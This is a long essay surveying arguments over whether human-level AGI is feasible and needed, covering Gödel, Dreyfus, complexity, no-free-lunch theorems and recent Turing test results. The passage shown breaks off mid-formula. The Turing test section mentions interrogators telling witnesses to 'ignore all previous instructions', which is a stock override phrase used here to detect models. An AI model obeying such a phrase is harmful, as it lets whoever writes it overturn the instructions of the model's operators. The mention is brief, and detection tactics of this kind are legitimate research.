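# Is human-level artificial general intelligence feasible, and does anyone need it?

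## What the doubt is about, and what the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine able to learn and carry out the wide range of cognitive tasks that people can. Machines have long beaten people at single tasks. IBM's chess program Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, but it was a special-purpose system, built only for chess, and could not have learned to sort mail. An AGI would take up new work without a redesign, much as a cook can retrain as a driver. Most of the debate concerns AGI at "human level", a phrase that has a definite meaning only when a speaker names the tasks and the standard, which might be the average adult or an expert in each field.

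Critics say that human-level AGI may not be feasible, and that nobody needs it because special-purpose systems can do what people want from machines. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) raise both doubts in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They call some definitions of AGI impossible to realise with finite resources, and they hold that an intelligence can be extremely useful without being general. AGI researchers assert the opposite on both points. Their conference's description of itself on Underline's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* page refers to the "necessity – and feasibility" of returning to the original goals of AI.

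### Two independent claims

A person can hold either doubt without the other, so there are four possible positions. A complete sceptic thinks AGI both infeasible and unneeded. Someone else may think it infeasible but badly needed, as most people would regard a perpetual-motion machine. A third position is that AGI is feasible but unneeded. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that the industry should concentrate on specialised tools for particular problems, and that argument could stand even if a laboratory built an AGI. The AGI researchers hold that AGI is both feasible and needed. A working AGI would therefore refute only the doubt about feasibility, and a list of urgent uses would refute only the doubt about need.

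Each claim also has a strong and a weak version. A machine is feasible in principle if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out. It is feasible in practice if people could build it with the ideas, money, energy and time available to them. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden accepted that human-level AGI is feasible in principle but doubted that it is feasible in practice, because of the difficulty and cost. A proof of impossibility would hold regardless of date or budget, whereas a judgement that something costs too much can stop being true when prices or methods change.

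"Nobody needs it" can mean that nobody will buy AGI or that no purpose requires it. These are different claims, since people buy many things that none of their purposes require and may be unwilling to pay for something that a purpose does require. AGI is practically necessary only if some stated purpose calls for it and cheaper or simpler means would fail. Marcus cites a study by MIT's NANDA initiative in which 95 percent of companies that ran AI pilots found little or no return. This is some evidence about how eagerly firms will keep buying the general-purpose products the study covered, but hardly any about whether a purpose requires a general machine. *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-star Goal of AI Research* (2025) raises a separate objection about research policy, urging research communities to drop AGI as the goal that guides their work. A reader could accept that advice and still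 expect some company to build and sell AGI.

The two doubts are connected through money. Investors fund expensive machines when they expect customers, so weak demand could prevent a feasible machine from being built. And if a general machine became cheap enough, it might replace many special-purpose ones even though no single purpose had required it.

### A short history of the aim

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines with abilities comparable to the human mind's. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel (2012) name two projects that pursued this goal. One was the General Problem Solver, a program with which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried to simulate human thought. The other was Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project of the 1980s. Both projects fell short of the goal. Simon had predicted in 1965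 that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do.

During the 1970s and 1980s, most researchers turned to domain-specific problems and single cognitive functions. Researchers have never agreed on whether this was an improvement. Defenders say it brought rigour, replacing intuition with theorems and experiments, and toy examples with real applications. Wang and Goertzel acknowledge the practical achievements but see a fragmented field whose results may not fit together into one system with general intelligence.

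Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a discussion of automated military production. It caught on after 2002, when Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss chose it for a book title. In his chapter for that book, *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) described general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". The book came out in 2006, the same year that around 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop. A conference series followed in 2008 and a journal in 2009. In his preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), the volume of workshop papers, Goertzel conceded that nobody had yet created a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, and claimed only that researchers now had the tools for serious attempts. Many in this small community used "AGI" to mean what "AI" had originally meant.

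Large language models then changed who used the term "AGI". These are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and use tools. According to Wang's online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026), many people have treated "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing since ChatGPT was released. People outside mainstream AI had coined the label to set themselves apart from it, but now the mainstream uses the label most. A critic of "AGI" may therefore mean a research design from 2007 or a commercial chatbot, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

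### Three senses of "AI"

Much of the confusion is older than the chatbots. Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, distinguish three things that people mean by "AI":

- **A system that behaves exactly like a human mind.** This is what the general public has in mind, largely from science fiction. Its best-known form is a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses with it in writing and takes it for a person.
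- **A system that solves particular problems that only human minds could solve before.** A chess program qualifies. So, in the three authors' view, does almost everything in the standard AI textbooks, including deep learning.
- **A system with the same cognitive functions as the human mind.** It would learn, reason, perceive and act, and its designers would treat these as parts of one capability. This is what AGI researchers mean by AGI.

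A machine could have the same functions as a human mind and still behave differently, because behaviour depends on experience as well as mechanism. Similarly, two nearly identical mathematical functions can give very different outputs when their inputs differ enough. To behave exactly like a person, a machine would need light sensors with the sensitivity, resolution and response time of the human eye, and people would have to treat it as human, which many would have no reason to do. Wang, Liu and Dougherty call this goal "Artificial Human Intelligence" and say they know of no AGI researcher who pursues it. Turing offered his test as a sufficient condition for thinking and allowed that machines might think quite differently from people.

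The three authors also deny that a special-purpose technique can become general by getting stronger, or that engineers can build a general system by combining special-purpose ones. Large language models make this position harder to defend than it was in 2018. Developers start by training them on the single task of predicting text, and the resulting models can do many other tasks. People still disagree about whether these models have the functions of a mind or only a very wide range of solutions, and the answer depends partly on which functions one counts as those of a mind.

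The 2018 paper was a reply to Braga and Logan, who had argued in the same special issue that strong AI and AGI, which they treated as one thing, are impossible, and had listed characteristics of minds that AI ignores. Wang, Liu and Dougherty accepted the list as a criticism of mainstream AI. But they objected that Braga and Logan assumed AGI research aims to reproduce human behaviour exactly, and equated its present state with that of special-purpose programs. They added that none of the 68 references in Braga and Logan's article came from the AGI conferences or journal.

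The same confusion can arise in any conversation about AGI. A critic might say that no computer will ever have a childhood, go hungry or grieve, and so none will ever behave as people do. An AGI researcher might answer that a computer could learn, reason and plan in any domain. Both may be right, because the critic is talking about human behaviour and the researcher about human functions. The same confusion can affect the question of whether anyone needs AGI. Piero Scaruffi argues that a truly human-level machine would bring human emotions with it, which is a strong objection to copying human behaviour but a weaker one to building a machine that shares only the functions. Enthusiasts make a similar mistake when they present a victory at the board game Go as a step towards a general mind.

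The researchers' reply makes their claim harder to test, however. Behaving "exactly like a person" is a demanding standard, but we can at least see when a machine fails to meet it. Whether a machine "has the same functions" as a person can be judged only at a particular level of description, and whoever chooses that level can tell a critic that he has picked the wrong one.

### What counts as general, and as human-level

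Wang's introduction quotes a definition that he and Goertzel offered in 2007, under which an AGI needs "the potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience", rather than the ability to solve all kinds of problems in all domains. This describes a learner, so a new system that could do almost nothing yet might qualify. The definition also answers the easiest objection, that no machine can solve every problem, since by Wang's account no AGI project ever set out to build such a machine. But unless someone specifies how much experience is needed and of what kind, the makers of a system that fails can always say it lacked the proper experience. "Any problem" is also a strong claim, and Wang and Goertzel weakened it in their 2012 chapter, where they wrote that general intelligence applies to various environments, not necessarily all possible ones, and that its solutions need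 not be correct or optimal.

Other definitions have different requirements. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions by whether the machine must already perform the tasks or be able to learn them, and by how wide the range of tasks is. The table applies that scheme to some of the best-known definitions of AGI, human-level AI or intelligence.

| Definition | What it asks for | Perform or learn | Range of tasks |
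|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson, 2005 | Doing people's jobs acceptably; the fraction of jobs measures progress | Perform | Paid work |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Perform | All computable environments |
| Wang and Goertzel, 2007 | Potential to solve any problem, given proper experience | Learn | Any domain |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Outperforming people, with high autonomy | Perform | Most economically valuable work |
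| Chollet, 2019 | Efficiency in acquiring new skills | Learn | A stated scope of tasks |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 ("competent" level) | Outperforming half of skilled adults | Perform | A wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Perform | Cognitive tasks |

These definitions describe different things. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang says the field's working definitions are not equivalent and are even incompatible, and prefers a different one, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system that took over most office work but stopped learning once released might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but would fail Wang's.

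The meaning of "human-level" varies in the same way. For Wang, Liu and Dougherty, a system reaches human level when its general mechanisms of thought resemble those of the human mind, even if its acquired skills overlap little with any person's. Let S(t) be a system's total score for solving problems at time t. Most tests measure S(t), but they identify intelligence with its rate of increase, S′(t). A conventional program may have a high score, but its S′(t) is zero because it never improves. Most machine-learning algorithms do improve, but their S′(t) falls towards zero as they near a ceiling. Wang, Liu and Dougherty want a system whose S′(t) stays at a positive constant, which a high score under the performance definitions does not establish.

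The critics' objections also depend on the definition. Goldfeder and colleagues call AGI infeasible mostly under definitions that demand strong performance on everything computable. They reject most definitions that take people as the measure because, they argue, human intelligence is itself specialised and should not be called "general". In place of AGI they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. They are therefore not among the critics who think that machines will never match us.

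Choosing a definition is partly a value judgment. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI's wording implies that work without economic value is less worth matching, and that a definition without physical tasks ranks the mental above the physical. OpenAI's definition also bears on the doubt about need, because a machine that meets it can do work that people pay for. It is therefore almost self-contradictory to say that nobody would want such a machine, although special-purpose systems might still do the same work for less.

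### What a judge has to settle

Wang lists eight objections that he and Goertzel answered in the same 2007 chapter. Some doubters say that nobody can build an AGI, or that general intelligence does not exist. Others say that special-purpose systems work better than general-purpose ones, or that existing AI research already covers the subject. The other four objections are that the attempt is premature, that it is hype, that it yields no results and that an AGI would be dangerous. Several of these concern feasibility, in principle or in practice. Only the comparison with special-purpose systems bears directly on need, and it is a claim about quality. A general machine might be worse at every familiar job and still be the only one able to take on an unfamiliar job. Danger is a separate matter, because a machine could be feasible and needed but too dangerous to build.

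Someone who wants to judge the dispute should take the questions in this order, because each answer fixes what the next question is about:

1. Which machine is in dispute, and on what tasks and by what standard would it count as human-level?
2. Does any law of logic, mathematics or physics rule that machine out?
3. If not, could people build it with the ideas, money, energy and time within their reach, and how close have present systems come?
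4. Would special-purpose systems serve the same purposes as well, or more cheaply?
5. Must a machine that capable have emotions, and would its users want it to express any?
6. Who, in the end, needs the machine, for what purpose, and who would pay for it?

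## Arguments that no computer could match the human mind

### The case from simulating the brain

The usual case for thinking human-level AGI feasible in principle starts from the brain:

1. The brain is a physical system, and thinking is something the brain does.
2. A computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as the purpose requires.
3. An accurate enough simulation of a brain, connected to suitable senses and means of action, would do the brain's cognitive work.
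4. Therefore some computer program could match a human mind.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, but all three are assumptions. Few scientists doubt that thinking is something the brain does, since drugs that act on the brain change how people think, and so do brain injuries. Anyone who believes in an immaterial soul can still reject that claim.

The premise about simulation rests on a conjecture about nature. In 1936 Alan Turing described a simple abstract computer, now called a Turing machine, and argued that it could carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea from calculations to all finite physical systems. His conjecture has good support, because physicists can compute the approximate behaviour of matter from known laws in many cases, but a single brain process that no computer could approximate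 would refute it.

Simulating a brain might also not be enough to do what a brain does. A simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, and the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer simulating thought does not think. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that where information is concerned, an imitation can be the real thing. For example, a simulated pocket calculator gives correct sums. If a task consists of answering questions or making plans, a good enough simulation performs it. Searle's objection applies more to consciousness and felt emotion, which most definitions of AGI do not require.

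The argument concludes only that a suitable program exists, so it supports feasibility in principle but not in practice. A claimed theorem about intractability concerns the separate difficulty of finding such a program by learning from data. Simulating a brain is also just one route to AGI, so a proof that nobody can do it would leave other routes open.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), tried to prove that people can do mathematics that no computer can. They relied on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them, stated so precisely that a computer could check every proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and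 its negation.

Take any consistent formal system F that contains basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. G is a statement about whole numbers, but by way of a numerical code it amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, then F could also confirm that it had done so, which would amount to proving the negation of G, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never proves G, and since that is just what G states, G is true. Lucas's argument against machines adds a human mathematician:

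1. Suppose a computer could match a mathematician's reasoning about numbers. The sentences it could ever establish would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, F does not prove its own sentence G.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So she can establish something that the computer cannot, and the computer did not match her after all.

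Giving the computer G as an extra axiom does not help, because the enlarged system has a new unprovable sentence of its own.

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician sees that G is true. Gödel proved only that G is true if F is consistent. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the computer can prove this too. To assert G itself, the mathematician must know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to be a complete description of her mathematical reasoning. She may never have seen that description, and it might be far too long to check. Turing had already remarked in 1950 that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines.

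Even great logicians have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic as a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that its axioms led to a contradiction. Lucas replied to this kind of example that an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence, while people who contradict themselves do not believe everything. But a computer need not accept every sentence either. Engineers can write a program that makes mistakes, detects some of them and retracts them. Like a mathematician's, its statements over the years would not form one consistent set of theorems. Turing held in 1947 that nobody should expect a machine to be both infallible and intelligent.

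Penrose tried to repair the argument in his second book. Suppose I discover that my mathematical reasoning is the system F. I trust my reasoning, so I take F to be sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. If I add the statement "I am F" to F and call the result F′, I must take F′ to be sound as well, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can prove whatever I can work out on the assumption that I am F, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that I am not F. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not minds are computers. If so, Penrose's contradiction gives no reason to think that minds are not computers.

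Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Gödel's theorem in 1967, that a person who is a Turing machine may be unable to find out which one. Solomon Feferman, reviewing Penrose's second book in 1995, listed errors in its logic and doubted that what mathematicians do in practice resembles the output of a formal system. Gödel himself claimed less than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture he said that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human mind can ever solve. He believed that the mind surpasses machines, but did not claim to have proved it.

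The Gödel argument therefore depends on the premise that people know their own mathematical reasoning to be consistent, and nobody has given a good reason to believe this. Penrose accepted that the brain is a physical system, so he inferred from the argument that something in the brain follows physical laws that no computer can simulate. He suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells, under laws of quantum gravity that physicists have not yet worked out. If he is right, the simulation argument has a false premise, but his main reason for expecting such a process was the Gödel argument.

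### Tacit knowledge and the body

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote about AI from the 1960s onwards, was more interested in ordinary skill than in proofs. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot put it into words. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and people know how close to stand to a stranger without having learned a rule. AI programs of the time consisted mostly of facts and rules that programmers had written down, and programmers could not write down knowledge that nobody could state.

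A machine that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), who are themselves critics of AGI, describe how this works for spam filters in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. Engineers collect a large number of emails, along with records of which ones people moved to the spam folder, and an optimisation program adjusts an enormous equation until its outputs match those decisions. Nobody has to explain what makes a message spam, and often nobody can follow how the finished equation decides, so the filter has acquired something like a tacit skill. Dreyfus's original argument depended on the premise that a program can contain only knowledge that somebody has stated, and machine learning has shown this to be false.

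Dreyfus later acknowledged that his criticism of written rules did not apply to neural networks, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland took up this argument in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). His central claim is that computers are not in the world. He argues that people learn what things mean by having a body, growing up and taking part in a culture, and that a computer without these experiences will never acquire humanlike intelligence, however much data it processes.

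One reply to Fjelland is that a mind does not need its own body to learn what people learn through theirs, because billions of people have written much of it down. Experiments are needed to find out how far text can replace experience. Another reply is to accept that a body is necessary and give the computer one. Rapaport revives Turing's suggestion that an AGI might need a childhood among people. This would require a new theory of how such a machine learns, but its learning would still be computation. The shortcomings of programs without bodies suggest at most that the first AGI will need a robot body and several years with patient people. To conclude that AGI is impossible, Fjelland needs the much stronger premise that no computer-controlled body could ever take part in the world in the right way, and those shortcomings do not establish it.

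### The argument from complexity

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Rapaport also taught. Rapaport reconstructs their argument in nine steps, of which these carry the weight:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
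2. It is mathematically impossible to model a complex system in a way that predicts its behaviour.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, and that requires a model that predicts what the brain will do.
4. Therefore human-level AGI is impossible.

For Landgrebe and Smith, a complex system is non-ergodic, meaning that describing it by averages over space and time loses information, and non-Markovian, meaning that its behaviour depends on more than the previous step or two. Rapaport grants that the brain is like this. He objects that they come close to defining complex systems as ones that nobody can model reliably enough for engineering, in which case calling the brain complex already assumes much of what they want to prove. He also quotes a textbook on complex systems by Thurner and colleagues, which Landgrebe and Smith rely on. It describes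 such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

Rapaport's main criticism concerns the word "impossible", which could mean that no known mathematics will do the job or that no mathematics ever could. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the latter, and compare their claim with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. No program can do this, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. But Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that someone models a complex system. They review existing methods, find them all inadequate, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that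 the revolution would have to matter more than the invention of the calculus, and that he and Landgrebe "are not holding our breath". Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith's review supports only the weaker claim, that known mathematics is inadequate, and their 2019 paper in fact refers to what is possible "given our current mathematics".

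The argument's claim that emulating the brain is the only route is even weaker. Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. One system simulates another's behaviour if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs by any method. It emulates the other if it also works in the same way, using the same algorithm and perhaps the same data structures. A calculator that multiplies 17 by 23 simulates a schoolchild doing the same calculation, but doesn't emulate her. Rapaport says simulation is enough for most AI researchers. There is also no generic human brain to copy, because people vary, and a human-level machine needs only to fall somewhere within the human range.

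Landgrebe and Smith set a much higher standard for self-driving cars, asking for reliability that only a mathematical proof could give. Human drivers offer no such proof and often have accidents, so Rapaport would instead compare the number of serious accidents that human drivers and self-driving cars have. He likens Landgrebe and Smith's whole argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

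Weather is a useful test of the claim that a model has to predict. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith named the global climate system as another process that eludes mathematical modelling. Forecasters cannot say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, because small errors in atmospheric measurements grow until, after about two weeks, a day-by-day forecast is of little use. Yet when scientists run similar equations for decades of simulated time, the simulations produce depressions, monsoons and winters that look much like real ones. Simulated storms form, move and die away as real storms do, though they fall on the wrong days.

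AGI needs this sort of realism. A machine that converses at human level has to reply as some competent person might, but it does not have to match what a particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith warn in their book that even an approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. This is a serious problem for predicting what Jack will say next, but a much smaller one for building a machine that talks sensibly to him. Weather shows that an unpredictable system can be simulated realistically, but this does not establish that anyone can simulate a brain, because meteorologists know the main equations of the atmosphere and nobody has anything comparable for the brain.

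So the argument depends on the premise that only a predictive emulation of the brain would do, and that premise is probably false. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument in the revised and expanded second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to the publisher's notes, the new edition applies the argument to large language models and adds a chapter on the limits of physics. It also adds a discussion of knowing how as opposed to knowing that, which is close to Dreyfus's old theme.

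### Whether a program can hold a human conversation

In their 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith made the narrower, checkable claim that no program could emulate human dialogue in general. They took the ability to converse as a necessary condition of AGI, because a general machine that could not understand what people tell it would be of limited use, whether it moved goods, processed insurance claims or answered the telephone. They also thought that definitions of intelligence that don't refer to people are too broad. If intelligence is the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, then a one-millimetre worm with 302 neurons is intelligent, because it can reproduce in a compost heap. They then gave three reasons for their claim about dialogue.

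The first is that dialogue fits no known type of mathematical model. Many models of processes in time rely on the Markov property, which holds when the next state depends only on the present one:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ)

Conversation does not work this way. In their example, something Mary says in round 7 reminds Jack of a remark from round 3, which in turn reminds him of an experience Mary knows nothing about, and his answer surprises her. But a large language model computes the next words from the conversation so far, including round 3, as long as the text fits within its limit, so it does not need the equation to hold.

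Landgrebe and Smith also argued that human dialogue varies without end, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. But children learn to converse after hearing a finite number of sentences, so not every learner has to meet nearly every kind of conversation in advance. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a child's body and intentions help her learn, which brings back the dispute about embodiment. The remaining question is how well a given learning method generalises, and no theorem in their paper settles it.

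Their other reason was that much of what speakers mean is implicit and never appears in a transcript. That is true, but human listeners also have to infer implicit meaning from words, faces and circumstances, and they often get it wrong.

The evidence available when they wrote supported their view. They reviewed XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot, and found that programs of its kind gave bland answers and grew less coherent as a conversation went on. These flaws, they wrote, would make anyone "realise immediately that they are not dealing with a human being". They also noted that GPT-2, an early large language model, had correctly answered only 4.1 percent of the questions in one test. They held that the obstacles were mathematical, so they did not expect more data or better training to remove them.

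*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment that bears directly on this, and the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), gives the details. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", another participant and a computer program, who both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which witness was human. Each participant played four games as interrogator and four as witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

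The researchers gave some of the language models only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table shows how often interrogators took each program for the human.

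| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators could not tell the program from the human, they would pick the program half the time. Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50 percent. This standard is slightly uncomfortable because a small experiment can miss a real difference, which is partly why LLaMa passes with 45 percent among undergraduates. The problem does not affect GPT-4.5 with the persona, whose rate was significantly above 50 percent in both groups. Interrogators therefore did notice a difference between the witnesses but drew the wrong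 conclusion from it. In earlier three-party tests, interrogators had detected older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran another experiment with 15-minute games. It had 205 participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. Particle News' *Study finds GPT‑4.5 can be mistaken for a human in short text chats* gives GPT-5's rate as 59.3 percent, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test, Study Finds* also reports that models passed in the longer games.

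*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed the Turing test in Finland, in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English. It also mentions that other versions of the test have given different results. The pass mark is also open to interpretation. People often attribute to Turing a standard of fooling 30 percent of interrogators after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure comes from his prediction about the year 2000. His criterion was whether interrogators would be wrong as often with a machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman.

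Landgrebe and Smith can fairly say that none of this meets their conditions. They had already argued that Turing's version of the test is not a useful criterion for AGI. They wanted spoken conversations of any length, with a machine that can see the other person and does more than react to questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators typed, sent the first message and finished within 15 minutes. The persona result also gives Landgrebe and Smith some support. They had written that a machine has no identity of its own and would need a cover story like an undercover agent's, and GPT-4.5's rate fell from 73 to 36 percent without a persona.

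Even so, the experiment seriously weakens Landgrebe and Smith's reasons. A five-minute chat between strangers who may raise any subject has endless variety, dependence on earlier remarks and unspoken meaning. Landgrebe and Smith thought that machines struggle to interpret even a single sentence. If the obstacles were mathematical, they should have shown up in the short games too. The premise that no program can model open-ended dialogue must now be restricted to long, spoken, face-to-face conversation, and they offer no proof that the mathematics is different there.

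The test is weaker evidence about intelligence in general. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, probably because the models had been trained on so much writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. This counts against the expectation that a lack of bodily experience would show in conversation, though a machine that can describe riding a bicycle may still be unable to ride one. Bergen himself says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Although Rapaport criticises Landgrebe and Smith, he thinks that language models only appear to understand what they say. But the 2019 claim was about behaviour, so a program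 can refute it without understanding anything.

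## Arguments that general learning is impossible

The programs that passed the Turing test had learned to converse from examples of human writing. Mathematicians have proved that learning from examples has limits, and some critics think these limits rule out a machine that could learn everything people can. They cite a family of theorems from the 1990s about averages over all possible problems and a 2024 theorem about machines that learn to behave like people. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues more simply that people are not general learners either, so the phrase "general intelligence" describes nothing.

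### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no method of learning beats any other on average across all possible problems. A year later he and William Macready proved a similar result for optimisation, the search for the best of many options. Computer scientists call these results no-free-lunch theorems because a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

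The smallest useful case has three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no. They might be three plants, labeled by whether they are poisonous. A rule gives every input a label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules. Suppose a learner finds out that A is yes and B is no, and must guess the label of C.

| Rule | A | B | C | Agrees with what the learner has seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
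| 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | **yes** |
| 4 | yes | no | no | **yes** |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Only rules 3 and 4 remain, and they give C different labels, so either guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other. The same is true whatever the labels of A and B. Averaged over all eight rules, every learner is therefore right about C half the time, the same as a coin flip. This also holds for larger cases. With N inputs there are 2ᴺ rules, and after the learner has seen m labels, 2ᴺ⁻ᵐ rules remain. Half of them label any given unseen input "yes".

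The proof applies to any learner, human or machine. Averaged over all rules, even a botanist with forty years' experience does no better than a coin flip. Since people learn despite this limit, the theorem doesn't rule out machines that learn as well as people do.

The botanist succeeds because the rules in nature are not random. Closely related plants often contain the same poisons, so what she knows about one is evidence about the next. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this reply precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. At most one in 512 strings of a given length has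 a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Averaging over all rules therefore means averaging over labels with almost no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues prove that on a large enough set of random labels, no model of limited size is likely to do noticeably better than guessing.

Real data do have patterns. The researchers trained neural networks on tables of data and on two standard collections of small images, then used the networks to compress the labels. For most of the tables, the result was much smaller than a plain list of labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random. They also trained networks designed for photographs on tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged as images. The networks still learned, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3, an early large language model, assigned much higher probabilities to simple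 number sequences than to complicated ones, and even untrained language models showed a bias in the same direction.

So one learner can do well on many kinds of problem if the problems have simple patterns and the learner prefers simple patterns. Where problems need different methods, one program can contain several and test each on data held back from training. Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing a method this way loses little accuracy, even with many candidates. Success on these data sets shows that we can learn very little about the problems we actually have from an average over all possible rules. But people had thought all of these data sets worth collecting, and success on them doesn't establish that a single learner could master everything people do.

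Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem against definitions of AGI that cover everything computable. They argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give each task only a share that approaches zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but when tasks have patterns in common, work on one also helps with others. Shared patterns can't make a machine perform well at everything computable, because most computable tasks have no pattern to share. Human-level AGI has to do far fewer tasks, and it doesn't have to be the best possible at any of them.

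### A theorem about imitating people

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that human thought is a form of computation. On that view, some program would behave as people do. But they claim that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time, and they offer a proof.

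The proof concerns a task called AI-by-Learning. An imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can draw example pairs (s, b) from a fixed probability distribution D, where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves at least slightly like a person.

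To say what "slightly" means, let n be the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The program succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

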